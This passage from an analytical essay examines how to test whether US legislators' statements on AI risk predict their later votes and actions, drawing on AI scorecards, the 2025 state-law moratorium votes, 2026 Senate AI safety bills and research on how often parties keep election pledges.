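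The NOTUS categories combine several things a coder would want to keep apart. A member who fears extinction and a member who dislikes data centres in her district are both "critical". A senator who wants faster building permits is "positive", even if he also favours strict rules on the most powerful models. The labels describe general attitudes well enough for an article about which party likes AI more, but they are much less useful for predicting a vote on a particular bill. They also don't record how specific a statement was, its audience or its date.

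### What happened when NOTUS wrote to members

Mathur then emailed the members to ask whether they agreed with their label, which the LessWrong survey had not done. Ten gave interviews and 38 sent statements. Communications staff for Democrats in the "critical" column also called, emailed and texted anxiously to say that "critical" was an oversimplification and that their boss had a nuanced view. About a dozen Democrats left the category as a result. Had they stayed, the share of Democrats marked critical would have been about nine percentage points higher than the nearly 60 percent that NOTUS reported.

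One of them, Dave Min, had said at the April roundtable that unless Congress started thinking "properly and aggressively and proactively" about AI, "I fear that we're going to have a revolution on our hands." Mathur recorded him as critical. After the email, Min sent a statement praising AI for "tremendous innovation that is exciting in so many ways". He added that AI also created challenges that lawmakers had to be "thoughtful and proactive about addressing", including safety concerns and potentially huge effects on workers. Mathur then changed his label to "mixed".

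Under the coding scheme above, Min's two statements are closer than their labels suggest. In April he predicted that people in members' districts would soon feel "impacts", without saying what those would be. In his reply to NOTUS he named safety and jobs, so the milder statement was more specific about the danger. Both times he called for Congress to be proactive but named no bill or policy. The tone, audience and occasion differed. In April he was speaking to colleagues, AI executives and academics at a roundtable on AI, while in the reply he was correcting a label that a reporter was about to publish. However, his office had published an account of the roundtable, including the line about revolution, on its own website.

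Neither label helps much in predicting how Min will vote, because he had not said how he would vote. It would have been better to keep both statements, each with its date and audience, than to replace one with the other. If Min later opposes a safety bill, an observer who has only the word "mixed" will see nothing odd. Having both statements would at least let the observer ask which audience he was being frank with.

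Only one Democrat marked "positive" objected to the label, and the only Republican request for a change came from a staffer who wanted "mixed" upgraded to very positive. So some Democrats evidently thought that a reputation for hostility to AI would hurt them, while Republicans apparently did not mind a reputation for liking it. Mathur mentions campaign money from the AI industry and sincere concern about China as possible reasons. A Democrat's acceptance of the "critical" label when invited to change it is evidence of commitment, but weak evidence, because many may not have read the email.

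A further problem with the final table is that its labels partly reflect how members wish to be seen if they replied, but are Mathur's reading of the public record for the other 200 or so. A "mixed" label may therefore partly reflect whether a member has an attentive press office. Almost anyone can also supply a balancing sentence on request. Sanders, one of the AI industry's firmest critics in Congress, posted a video in November 2025 whose caption asked whether AI was inherently bad and answered "Of course not."

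### Silence

Having no recorded view does not mean a member is opposed. She may sit on committees that never deal with AI, nobody may have asked her, or the search may have missed what she said. The number of members with a recorded view also depends heavily on how a survey searches and how much evidence it requires. In the two surveys, Claude found substantial quotes for about 380 members, while NOTUS found enough to classify only 256, so more than a hundred members had a recorded view in one survey but not the other.

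Roe left the 151 members without quotes off the plots, which avoids inventing positions for them. But testing whether talk about AI risk predicts anything requires knowing what the members who never talked about it went on to do, so they should stay in the data under their own code. Members who declined to answer when asked should have a separate code. Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as leader on 1 December 2026, had not said whether he supported a joint committee on AI that his defeated rival had backed. Silence from a party leader in a contest where the issue had come up is probably more informative than silence from a backbencher. An open admission of indifference is a third case, because in cheap-talk models it is the message a listener can most readily believe.

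Several scorecards grade politicians even where they have been silent. The Center for AI Policy stated that a red light meant only that a campaign website did not mention AI, but a voter glancing at one could easily take it for a bad position. Grades for silence are harder to notice on the website of OpenPolicy AI, which scores all 100 senators on how well they match five AI principles drawn up by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. OpenPolicy AI's *Christopher Murphy* gives the Connecticut Democrat 76, 100 and 100 percent on the three principles for which it lists evidence, and 50 percent on safety and accountability, for which it lists none. His overall score of 75 is the average of all five, but averaging only the principles with evidence would have given him 92. OpenPolicy AI's *Ron Wyden* gives an overall score of 87, which would be 96 without the accountability score,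 for which it lists no evidence.

So if the site has no information about a senator's views on a topic, the senator appears to be half in favour. OpenPolicy AI's *All Politicians* lists 34 senators at exactly 80 percent, including Sanders and Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican. Eight more share a score of 30 percent with 26 percent confidence, including Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Tammy Baldwin, a Wisconsin Democrat. The site probably has very little evidence on most of the 34, and the same few items produce the same number, since senators with such different politics are unlikely to hold equally strong views on AI.

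### Noise

Model scores are rough even where evidence exists. Roe acknowledged in the comments that this kind of scoring is noisy, but maintained that there was much more signal than noise and suggested that rerunning it with more detailed instructions might give much more useful results. Roe averaged the answers GPT-4o might have given, weighted by their probability, so if the model was equally likely to answer 90 or 30, the member got 60. Averaging reduces random variation, but it gives a member whose quotes can be read in two opposite ways the same score as one whose quotes clearly show moderate worry.

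Some errors are systematic, so averaging will not remove them. Foley used language models to match 418,350 speeches given in Congress between 1994 and 2022 with questions from a national opinion survey. A small model selected the speeches relevant to a question, and a larger one judged whether the speaker agreed with it. Early versions made serious errors when an official attacked a bill. The larger model based its answer on the hostile tone and answered "disagree", even when the official was attacking a military budget for being too large and so agreed that military spending should fall. Results improved greatly once the instructions asked whether the official shared the voter's view. Anyone coding statements on AI could make the same mistake. If a senator denounces a safety bill as a gift to the industry, a careless coder, whether human or model, will group her with senators who think the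 bill goes too far.

Comparing databases over time is riskier still. *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (Amram, 2026), posted on LessWrong that November, counts 42 senators and 120 House members in the next Congress who have made statements taking catastrophic AI risk seriously. That is almost eight times the 21 members on Roe's list from ten months earlier. Some of the increase may be real, since AI was in the news for much of 2026. But Roe was looking for members who took AGI seriously and Amram for members who took catastrophic risk seriously, and the election had changed who was in Congress. Claude did the first round of grading, and Amram then checked nearly all the senators but had not been able to check the House as thoroughly, so the Senate figure deserves more trust.

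Clerical errors matter too. OpenPolicy AI dates one Senate vote, on an amendment by Marsha Blackburn to strike an AI provision, to 1 July 2001. The vote took place in 2025, and Blackburn did not enter the Senate until 2019. Since the site gives older evidence less weight, a calculation that used the printed date would give too little weight to one of the most important AI votes the Senate has held.

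### Using a vote to predict itself

In a study of prediction, the most serious mistake is to count a politician's actions as evidence of her views and then ask whether her views predict her actions. In a hypothetical legislature of 100 members, 20 sponsor an AI safety bill and 40 have made critical remarks about AI. Those 40 include 8 of the 20 sponsors and 32 of the other 80 members, which is 40 percent of each group. Knowing that a member made such a remark therefore doesn't help predict whether she will sponsor the bill.

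Now suppose a database marks a member as "critical" if she either made a critical remark or sponsored the bill. Of the 52 members it marks as critical, 20 (38 percent) sponsored the bill, while none of the other 48 did. Being "critical" now seems to predict sponsorship very well, but only because the database counted every sponsor as critical.

NOTUS based its labels partly on members' actions, not only on their statements. Mathur gave sponsorship of the GUARDRAILS Act, which aims to preserve state AI regulations, as an example of what would probably make a member "critical". Using the labels to predict which members would back similar bills would therefore be partly circular. This is not a problem for the article, which set out to describe where members stood. The database could still be used for prediction if someone went back through it and kept only the labels that rest on statements.

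OpenPolicy AI has this fault in a stronger form, because its scores combine statements with actions by design. *Our Scoring Formula* lists votes, sponsorships, committee actions and public statements as the evidence behind every score. A floor vote has a weight of 1.0, sponsoring a bill 0.9 and cosponsoring one 0.7, while a statement has a weight of 0.6 if made in committee, 0.4 in a press release and 0.2 on social media. Claude classifies each item and fixed arithmetic then produces the score, which makes the result easier to audit but still combines statements with actions. Murphy is the clearest example of the problem. He is on Roe's list because of what he has said, mostly about lost jobs and the spiritual effects of AI, but his OpenPolicy score rests on cosponsorships and one vote, with no statements. Schumer's score, in OpenPolicy AI's *Charles Schumer*, is also based on sponsorships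 and a vote. A high score for either man reflects what he has done and doesn't show whether his statements could have predicted it.

Newsweek similarly combined voting records, sponsorships and public statements in its September 2026 AI scorecard of 537 members, according to Newsroom America's *Newsweek Maps Congress on AI as Putin Aide Warns on Trade* (2026). Pooling is reasonable for a voter who wants a quick summary of her representative, but it hides the politician whose votes don't match her statements. A commenter on Roe's survey who works in policy warned that a member can say she is concerned about a problem and then vote against every bill that addresses it, because every bill has flaws she can use as an excuse. A pooled score puts that member somewhere in the middle, next to colleagues who have said and done very little.

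Researchers should record words and actions in separate columns and use the words to predict only later actions. Roe's and Amram's databases are better starting points because they are meant to record what members said, but they still need some cleaning. When Krishnamoorthi expresses his concern by announcing a bill, the statement and the sponsorship are almost one event, so his sponsorship shouldn't count as a successful prediction. Amram also plans to update the grades every week, so a member's June grade may reflect a speech explaining her vote in May. Anyone who wants to test the grades against votes in 2027 should save a dated copy before those votes.

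## Choosing the votes and actions to compare it with

A coder who has recorded what a senator said about AI must then choose which of her later actions to compare it with. A bad choice can determine the result in advance. Almost everyone who warned about AI will seem to have kept their word if the coder picks a vote that nearly every senator cast the same way, while almost nobody will if the coder picks a bill that never left committee.

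An action is worth comparing with a senator's statements if a senator with different views on AI would probably have acted differently. Often she would have acted the same way, perhaps because her party had decided the matter, the outcome was already settled, or the bill was mostly about something else. The action also has to concern the danger the senator talked about. The table ranks the usual options, starting with the most revealing.

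| Behaviour | What it can reveal | What most often spoils it |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on a single provision that splits her own party | Which side she takes when her party doesn't decide for her | Such votes are rare |
| Amendment that she forces to a vote | Whether she will annoy her leaders over this issue | She may know that it will fail |
| Objection to a colleague's bill | Whether she would rather take the blame than let it pass | She may dislike only the wording or the sponsor |
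| Private negotiation | What she would give up for a deal | Outsiders hear only what the participants tell them |
| Sponsorship | Which policy she will put her name to | It costs little if the bill can't pass |
| Inaction | Her priorities, if she controls the agenda | Most members can't make a bill move |
| Vote on a large package, or a nearly unanimous vote | Her party, or nothing | Almost everything |

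The order is rough, since an objection from a senator who routinely objects may reveal less than a bill that puts its sponsor at odds with a president of her own party. But the best-known AI votes in Congress, on a 2025 attempt to stop states from regulating AI, belong in the bottom row.

### The moratorium in the House

In May 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, usually called the moratorium, to a large budget bill. They used reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass tax and spending measures with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes most bills need. The ban covered state laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI systems, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Before the bill left the House, Republicans exempted laws that impose criminal penalties.

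The only recorded House vote that was clearly about the moratorium alone took place in committee. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, proposed an amendment to remove the moratorium, which he called an "unprecedented giveaway to Big Tech". Privacy Daily (2025) reported that the amendment failed by 24 votes to 29.

That vote is probably a weak test, even though it was a recorded vote on a single provision. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Full Committee Markup* (2025), the official list of the session's votes, shows the same 24–29 result for the other two amendments to that part of the bill and for Pallone's motion to stop for the night and resume at 9 a.m. Since the committee split the same way over AI and over its schedule, members were probably following their parties on both. S&P Global (2025) noted that AI had previously been an area of agreement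 between the parties.

The Republicans' reasons may also have differed. Brett Guthrie, the committee's chairman, said in the debate that Congress should work across party lines to create a single national standard. A Republican who wanted strict federal rules in place of state ones could have voted against Pallone's amendment, as could one who wanted no rules at all.

The full House never voted on the moratorium separately. Representative Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, tried to remove it, but the Rules Committee, which decides which amendments the House may consider, defeated the attempt. The Congressional Record's *Providing for Consideration of H.R. 1, One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2025) shows that late on 21 May Republicans called up the resolution that set the terms of debate and waived all procedural objections to taking up the bill.

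The House then passed the whole bill by 215 to 214, with one member voting "present" rather than yes or no. According to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of May 21, 2025* (2025), all 215 votes in favour came from Republicans, while two Republicans and all 212 Democrats who voted were against. Party alone would have correctly predicted 427 of the 430 votes. Because members had to accept or reject the moratorium along with the rest of the Republican budget, their votes on the bill may not reflect their views on the moratorium.

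Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for the bill, said the following month that she had not known the moratorium was in it and would have voted no if she had. The committee had fought over the provision a week before the vote, and MeriTalk reported that a House subcommittee debated it at a hearing on 21 May. But it was a small part of a very long bill, and a member who didn't sit on the committee could easily have missed it.

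Greene's vote is not evidence that she supported the moratorium, whether or not she was telling the truth. If she didn't know about the moratorium, her vote can't have expressed a view of it. If she did know, she accepted it for the sake of the rest of the bill, as a Republican who opposed it might well have done. Her claim that she would have voted no is more interesting, because the bill passed by one vote and her no would have defeated it. But she made the claim after the vote, when it committed her to nothing. By the time the House voted on the bill again in July, the Senate had removed the moratorium, so she never had to choose between supporting the bill and opposing the moratorium.

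### The 99–1 vote in the Senate

The Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz, published its own version on 5 June. According to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*, it kept the ban at ten years but tied it to $500 million in new broadband grants. The committee presumably did this to satisfy the Byrd Rule, which limits reconciliation bills to taxes and spending.

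Some Republicans objected because, Axios (2025) reported, they valued their own states' AI laws and did not want to put popular internet grants at risk. Over the last weekend of June, Blackburn agreed on a compromise with Cruz. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, the ban would last five years and apply to states that wanted a share of the half a billion dollars. It had some exemptions, but critics quoted by PBS said it would still have affected any state rule that put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

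The deal lasted until Monday. EPIC, a privacy group that opposed the ban, reports in *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025) that by the end of that day Blackburn had become a lead sponsor of an amendment to remove the moratorium. Her cosponsors included Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican. Cruz withdrew the compromise. According to the log of the Senate Daily Press Gallery (2025), the Senate began voting on Blackburn's amendment at 4:09 a.m. on 1 July and had adopted it by 4:24, by 99 votes to 1, with Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, casting the only vote against it.

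Cruz had written the Senate's moratorium and spent the weekend trying to save a version of it, yet he voted to remove it, so a senator could vote yes and still want the moratorium very much. Suppose 60 senators really opposed it and 40 would have liked some version to survive. If Tillis, who cast the only no vote, was one of the 40, then all 60 opponents and 39 of the 40 supporters voted yes. A yes vote is then only 1.03 times as common among opponents as among supporters, and learning that a senator voted yes raises the chance that she was an opponent from 60 percent to 60.6 percent.

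The one no vote is a little more informative about the senator who cast it. Tillis had announced two days earlier that he would not run again, which he said gave him the "pure freedom to call balls and strikes as I see fit". A senator with no election ahead has less reason to vote with the majority. But he was also one of three Republicans who voted against the whole budget bill later that day, so his no vote has no single obvious explanation.

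Opposition to the moratorium while it could still have survived is more informative than the final vote. Republicans held 53 seats, so if all 47 members of the Democratic side wanted the moratorium out, four Republicans were enough to remove it. The first four to commit risked losing a fight with Ted Cruz, the chairman of the Commerce Committee. Most of those who joined at 4 a.m., after Cruz had given up, risked nothing. A researcher studying this episode should therefore look for letters, interviews and cosponsorships from before 30 June, and give the vote itself almost no weight.

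Blackburn's actions that weekend reveal more about her than her vote does. She accepted the five-year version, which showed that she would let Washington restrict state AI laws on some terms. She then gave it up, citing "problems with the language", which showed that those terms mattered to her, or that the people complaining about them did. MS NOW pointed out that Tennessee already had a law against using AI to imitate someone's voice without permission, and wanting to protect that kind of law would explain both steps. It would be wrong to code her as a supporter of the moratorium on Sunday and an opponent on Tuesday, because she may have wanted the same thing throughout and decided that the deal didn't deliver it.

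Even a closer vote would have been a poor match for most warnings about AI. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell said that states could go on fighting robocalls and faked images and passing laws on driverless cars. A senator who fears human extinction had no special reason to think about that risk when voting, and might even have preferred the moratorium if she thought it would push Congress to write a federal law.

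The vote did not even predict senators' views on overriding state laws. Cruz, Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Republican majority leader John Thune all voted to remove the moratorium. Fourteen months later, they were negotiating a federal safety bill that would have blocked some state AI laws. They weren't necessarily inconsistent, because the 2025 moratorium would have overridden state rules without replacing them with federal ones.

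### How scorecards and voting scales choose votes

Two amendments on wind and solar power, voted on the same night as the 99–1 result, show what makes a vote useful for comparison. One by Jacky Rosen, a Nevada Democrat, failed 47–53, exactly along party lines, so knowing how a senator voted on it adds nothing to knowing her party. Mike Lee's amendment to end tax credits for wind and solar failed by a much wider margin, 21–79, but it divided the Republicans, 21 for and 32 against. The vote on Lee's amendment is more useful because it distinguishes between senators whom an observer would otherwise treat alike, and this matters more than how close a vote was.

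Groups that grade politicians have long had to choose which votes to count. The League of Conservation Voters, an American environmental group, scores each member of Congress by the percentage of selected votes on which the member agreed with the group, from 0 to 100. It says it counts only votes where members had "a real choice" about protecting the environment. *Rating the Legislative Environment* (Tibbetts, 1997) reports that Paul Brotherton, who edited the scorecard, left out the vote to renew the Safe Drinking Water Act because members had settled the bill in committee, so that "when it came to the floor, it was a done deal."

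By the same standard, a scorecard on AI should leave out the 99–1 vote. Including it would give Cruz and Cantwell the same mark on state regulation of AI, even though they took opposite sides in the debate. A group that wants its allies to look good has an incentive to include such votes, because almost everyone scores well on them.

Leaving votes out requires judgement, and people with different aims will judge differently. Tibbetts also describes a report card on the same Congress by H. Sterling Burnett, who chose laws partly by whether they reduced regulatory burdens and expanded individual liberty. Burnett thought that what Congress had failed to pass was more important than what it had passed. An environmental group and a critic of regulation could therefore honestly grade the same legislators on different events. The same would happen with AI if one researcher chose votes on state laws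 and another chose votes on data centres.

Political scientists often use nearly all recorded votes instead of choosing them by subject. NOMINATE, the best-known method, places legislators on an ideological scale so that those who vote alike are close together. For each vote, it also estimates a cutting line that separates predicted yes votes from predicted no votes. Voteview's *119th Congress > House > Vote 189* (2025), for example, shows the cutting line for the House's final vote on the budget bill, which passed 218–214.

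NOMINATE drops very lopsided votes because they contain almost no information about where members stand relative to one another. It therefore excludes the Senate's 99–1 vote on the moratorium, where a cutting line could at most separate one senator from the other 99, leaving the order of those 99 unknown.

Dropping lopsided votes doesn't solve the problem of the House vote. That vote was about as close as a vote can be, so it belongs in NOMINATE. It is a good measure of how members felt about the Republican budget, and becomes misleading only when someone reports a member's yes as a vote to stop states from regulating AI.

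A vote that crosses party lines can also be hard to interpret. In November 2026 the Senate passed, by 62 to 33, a bill to speed up permits for energy projects and make data centres pay for the energy they use. Associated Press' *Senate Approves Bill to Speed Up Permitting Reviews* (2026) reports that 15 Democrats voted for it, including Chuck Schumer, while two Republicans, Josh Hawley and Mike Rounds, voted against. The bill also weakened several environmental laws. A Democrat who wanted to be tough on data centres could vote yes because the bill made them pay, or no because it would help to build gas plants to power them. Researchers can't code the vote as for or against the AI industry without each senator's explanation.

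Politicians can also vote no because they want more regulation. In September 2026, Senate Democrats blocked a House bill that aimed to protect the public from energy costs caused by data centres. According to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*, they argued that it didn't go far enough. A database that coded votes by bill title would list them as defenders of data centres.

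Researchers should settle the list of votes in advance, as they do with the coding of statements, and note which side of each vote fits which statement and why.

### Bills that one senator can stop

In September 2026, after warnings from inside the AI industry, senators began offering AI safety bills on the Senate floor. On 16 September, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent (News, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). The bill would have required any advanced AI model sold in the United States to have a kill switch controlled by its developer, not the government. Kennedy worried that self-improving AI systems could, in the worst case, escape human control.

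Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, which was enough to stop the bill. He said Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that checks prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI and possible safeguards. Kennedy turned this down because he thought another study could cause more delay.

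Kennedy's request is weaker evidence than it seems. A request for unanimous consent takes a few minutes of floor time, and party leaders usually find out beforehand whether anyone will object, so a senator who makes one in public often expects to lose. The procedure would suit a senator who wanted credit for caring about AI without having to regulate it. Kennedy's request resembles James Vardaman's hopeless campaign against the Fifteenth Amendment.

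The bill is still more informative than a speech. Kennedy put a specific requirement in writing, so a coder can compare his future votes with it. He named loss of control as the danger, so the bill matches warnings about extinction better than a bill on data centres would. He did this the same week President Trump dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy", according to the Associated Press's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*. That gave a Republican some reason to keep quiet, though a bill that leaves the switch with the companies may not have annoyed the White House much.

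Kennedy's actions after the objection would be better evidence of whether he wants the bill to become law. Paul had complained that the mandate was too broad, so Kennedy could offer to limit it to a few of the most capable models. A sponsor who wants a law has much more reason to make that change than one who mainly wants a public argument. Kennedy could also try to attach the bill to must-pass legislation or press the committee to take it up.

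Two Oregon Democrats, Jeff Merkley and Ron Wyden, made more effort that November by holding up the final vote on the energy bill while they pushed for amendments, including a ban on data centres on public land. The Republican majority stopped them. But holding up a bill that 62 senators wanted irritates colleagues in both parties, so a senator who cared little about data centres would be unlikely to do it.

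An objection is usually stronger evidence than the request it responds to. By objecting, Paul accepted the risk that an opponent will one day call him the man who blocked the kill switch. However, he opposed a particular text and gave a reason that a supporter of narrower rules could share. His offer of a committee is ambiguous, because a senator might propose one either to learn about the risk or to kill the bill politely.

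Interpreting an objection also requires knowing the objector's habits. The press gallery's log for 1 July 2025 shows Paul breaking with most Republicans on several unrelated votes, including the budget bill. He often stands alone and is wary of federal mandates in general, so much of his objection could have been predicted without knowing his views on AI. The same objection from a senator who rarely objects would reveal more about that senator's views on AI.

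In the same month, Cruz blocked a Democratic bill to create an AI safety board. He was also negotiating a bill of his own that would have given the government new powers over AI companies, though someone who knew only about the block would probably have counted him as an opponent of federal oversight. His objection alone doesn't show whether he disliked the idea of a board, wanted to protect his own draft, or wanted to deny the Democrats a victory before an election.

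Neither episode shows what the silent senators thought. Once Paul had objected, none of the other 98 needed to object to the kill switch, and those who agreed with Kennedy couldn't help him by speaking.

### Negotiations that outsiders can't see

Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were meanwhile discussing a much more ambitious bill. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), citing a Senate aide and lobbyists, reported that the commerce secretary would be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The secretary could also send government auditors to test their products. The negotiators were considering letting the government block the release of models it thought unsafe, though companies could challenge such a block in federal court. States would lose the power to enforce their own laws on some of the risks.

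In principle, negotiation is among the most revealing things a legislator does, because each side has to decide what it would give up. A Republican who accepts government testing in exchange for overriding state laws has shown how much he values each. But outsiders see almost none of this. They know the contents of the September talks mainly from anonymous sources who had their own interests in what reporters wrote.

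The public remarks were much less specific. Thune told reporters that Congress could set guardrails against the more consequential threats without harming America's position in the AI race. Klobuchar said she was working towards government oversight of the greatest risks. Cantwell was more critical. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reports that she posted her concerns about the talks on X, and describes a dispute over how far the bill should go. When a senior senator publicly criticizes talks that members of her own party are taking part in, that is probably better evidence of real disagreement than a statement of goodwill is of agreement, because the criticism can hurt her standing with colleagues.

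By 16 September the window for Congress to act before the November election was "essentially shut", according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*. On 29 September, in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, Everett and Gold (2026) reported that Cruz and Klobuchar both expected no committee action before the election. Cruz said that without agreement "any markup would have to be during a lame duck", meaning that the committee could not vote on the bill until the weeks between the election and the new Congress in January. He said this frustrated him.

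The collapse of the talks doesn't show who caused it. Cruz may have wanted a law and failed to get Democrats to accept limits on the states. He may also have been content to talk until time ran out, since a senator who is negotiating is harder to accuse of doing nothing. His frustration fits both accounts, and so does Klobuchar's statement that she was still working on a deal. Trump had suggested on 14 September that he wouldn't sign new rules, which made negotiating less risky for everyone, because a senator who expects a veto can offer generous terms fairly safely.

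Better evidence may come later. If the negotiators publish a draft, a coder can see which powers each of them accepted in writing. If the talks fail and one of the senators introduces the text alone, the coder at least learns which version that senator would defend in public.

### Inaction

Most members of Congress do nothing about any given danger, including the ones they have warned about. Their inaction is weak evidence of their priorities, because few members can even get a vote on a bill. When the Senate talks stalled, Thune controlled the Senate's schedule and Cruz controlled the committee's. Klobuchar was in the minority and controlled neither, so her failure to produce a law is much weaker evidence of her priorities than their failure is of theirs.

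Even a leader's inaction needs interpreting. In 2024 a bipartisan group formed by Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and building safeguards around it. The Associated Press reported little follow-up. Schumer had more power than any other senator to change that, but he would still have needed Republican votes for most bills. He also had many other demands on the Senate's time, though how he chose to use that time reflects his priorities.

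Inaction will be easier to interpret from January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Lau and colleagues put their majorities at 56–44 in the Senate and at least 259–173 in the House. Committee chairs who spent 2026 calling for AI rules will be able to hold votes on them, so those who hold none can no longer say they lacked the power. Ordinary members will face a weaker test. More than two dozen House members have already joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, but joining doesn't require them to vote for anything.

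The new majority could also produce many misleading votes. According to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry. If Democrats are sure he will veto a strict AI bill, members who would be nervous about it becoming law can safely vote for it. Senators know the difference between a binding vote and a symbolic one. Tillis had supported one attempt to limit the war with Iran, but in November 2026 he voted against another, a resolution that would not have gone to the president for his signature. CBS News' *Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate* quotes him as saying it was "just a statement from Congress. I've made that statement." For every AI vote in 2027, a coder could ask whether supporters expected the measure to become law.

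Bundling could return even sooner. Mike Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, who disagreed about AI in September, both support adding limits on sales of advanced AI chips to the year-end defence bill. Members have many reasons to vote for a defence bill, such as soldiers' pay and bases in their districts. If Congress adds the chip limits, an observer will learn very little about a member's view of them from a yes vote on the final bill, and more from who tried to add or remove them.

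## Setting a baseline from kept promises and party lines

Many votes in Congress would have gone the same way if the member had never spoken about AI. A statement helps predict a member's behaviour only as far as it improves on a forecast from facts an observer already had, such as her party, her office and how often politicians in her position keep their promises. The accuracy of that forecast is the baseline. If an observer can predict 95 of a senator's next 100 votes from her party alone, also reading all her speeches can correct at most five predictions.

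Voters who care about climate change have the same problem. Wynes (2022) asks whether they should rely on what a candidate says or on some other rule of thumb. Party is the obvious one because it is easy to look up. The simplest guess is that each member votes with most of her party. Across five recent votes in Congress, the number of members this guess gets wrong varies widely.

| Vote | Votes that party predicts | Votes left over |
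|---|---|---|
| Jacky Rosen's amendment on wind and solar power, July 2025 | 100 of 100 | 0 |
| Senate removal of the moratorium on state AI laws, July 2025 | 99 of 100 | 1 |
| House budget bill containing the moratorium, May 2025 | 427 of 430 | 3 |
| Senate bill on energy permits and data centres, November 2026 | 78 of 95 | 17 |
| Mike Lee's amendment on wind and solar tax credits, July 2025 | 79 of 100 | 21 |

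Guessing by party got only three votes wrong on the House budget bill, so even a perfect reading of every member's speeches could have corrected only those three. On Lee's amendment, 21 Republicans voted against most of their party, and a researcher with good records of what they had said about renewable energy might have identified some of them beforehand. The table slightly overstates how well party predicts votes, because it takes each party's majority position from the result. Someone forecasting an AI vote in 2027 would have to guess that position first, which is easy for a budget but harder for a new subject.

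### What researchers count as a promise

A second kind of baseline comes from political scientists who check whether parties do what they promised. *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2017) is the largest comparison, covering over 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries, including the United States and the United Kingdom. The accepted manuscript, which has detailed breakdowns, covers 18,743 pledges from 54 campaigns.

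In their definition, a pledge commits a party to one specific action or outcome, and researchers must be able to establish clearly whether it happened. Firm language is neither necessary nor sufficient. "We favor" counts if the party's support is unequivocal, but "we will ensure that our government shows respect for families" does not, because nobody can test it. By the same rule, a party that favours compulsory audits of the most powerful AI models has made a pledge. Hakeem Jeffries sounded more determined when he said that AI required decisive action immediately, but his statement was not a pledge.

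Coders don't always agree on which statements count as pledges. Nine researchers independently read part of the Canadian Conservatives' 2008 manifesto and between them marked 99 statements as pledges. On average, a pair of researchers agreed on 74 percent of these. This measure is strict because it excludes agreement that a statement was not a pledge. Separate tests within several countries found 80 to 94 percent agreement.

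Researchers then searched laws, ministerial decrees, budgets and other sources, and marked each pledge as fully, partially or not fulfilled. When seven of them judged the same 40 pledges, pairs agreed 93 percent of the time on average. All seven used evidence gathered by one specialist on the country, so the test could not catch anything the specialist had missed. Still, people coding statements about AI will probably disagree more about whether a politician made a promise than about whether she kept it.

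For most of their analysis, Thomson and colleagues group partly kept promises with fully kept ones, which is generous to politicians. A government that promised to test all frontier models before release but passed a law to test only a few of them would presumably count as having kept its promise.

### How often parties keep their promises

Thomson and colleagues call a party "governing" if it held executive office after the election, whether or not it was in power during the campaign. The American figure below comes from their summary of the published article, and all the others come from the manuscript.

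| Whose pledges | Share at least partly fulfilled |
|---|---|
| Governing parties, all 12 countries | 59% (5,044 of 8,547) |
| British governing parties, 1974–97 | 86% (494 of 575) |
| US president's party | Over 60% on average |
| Swedish single-party minority governments | 87% (112 of 129) |
| Swedish majority coalition | 68% (92 of 135) |
| German opposition parties | 45% |
| Governing parties' promises to keep things as they were | 89% (671 of 755) |

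So parties in power keep most of their promises, contrary to what most voters believe. *Party Mandates and Democracy* (Royed, Naurin and Thomson, 2019) reaches the same conclusion for most of the 12 countries, most of the time. Britain's high rate owes a lot to its institutions. All five British governments in the manuscript were single-party majorities, and British opposition parties' pledges were less likely to come true than those of opposition parties elsewhere.

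Parties that govern alone keep more promises than parties that share power. In the manuscript, the odds that a party in a majority coalition keeps a pledge (the chance that it does divided by the chance that it doesn't) are 0.34 times those for a party governing alone with a majority. This is given in the text as a 76 percent reduction, but 0.34 means 66 percent. For example, if a party governing alone keeps 80 percent of its pledges, its odds are 4 to 1. The coalition party's odds would then be 1.36 to 1, which means keeping about 58 percent. The comparison allows for economic growth, how long the government lasted and several other differences.

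A single party governing without a majority keeps its pledges about as often as one with a majority. Canada's Liberals kept 72 percent of theirs in a minority government that lasted just over a year. Within coalitions, the odds that a pledge is kept are 85 percent higher for the prime minister's party, but controlling the relevant ministry makes no detectable difference. The gap between single-party governments and coalitions is less certain when only governments of the same country are compared. With all the controls added, the gap remains but is no longer statistically significant. One possible explanation is that a party governing alone always holds the prime minister's post.

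American presidents' parties are less likely to keep their promises than parties that govern alone in parliamentary systems. Thomson and colleagues estimate that a presidential system cuts the odds of a promise being kept by roughly two-thirds. However, the United States is the only presidential system in the data, so the estimate would also reflect anything else unusual about American politics.

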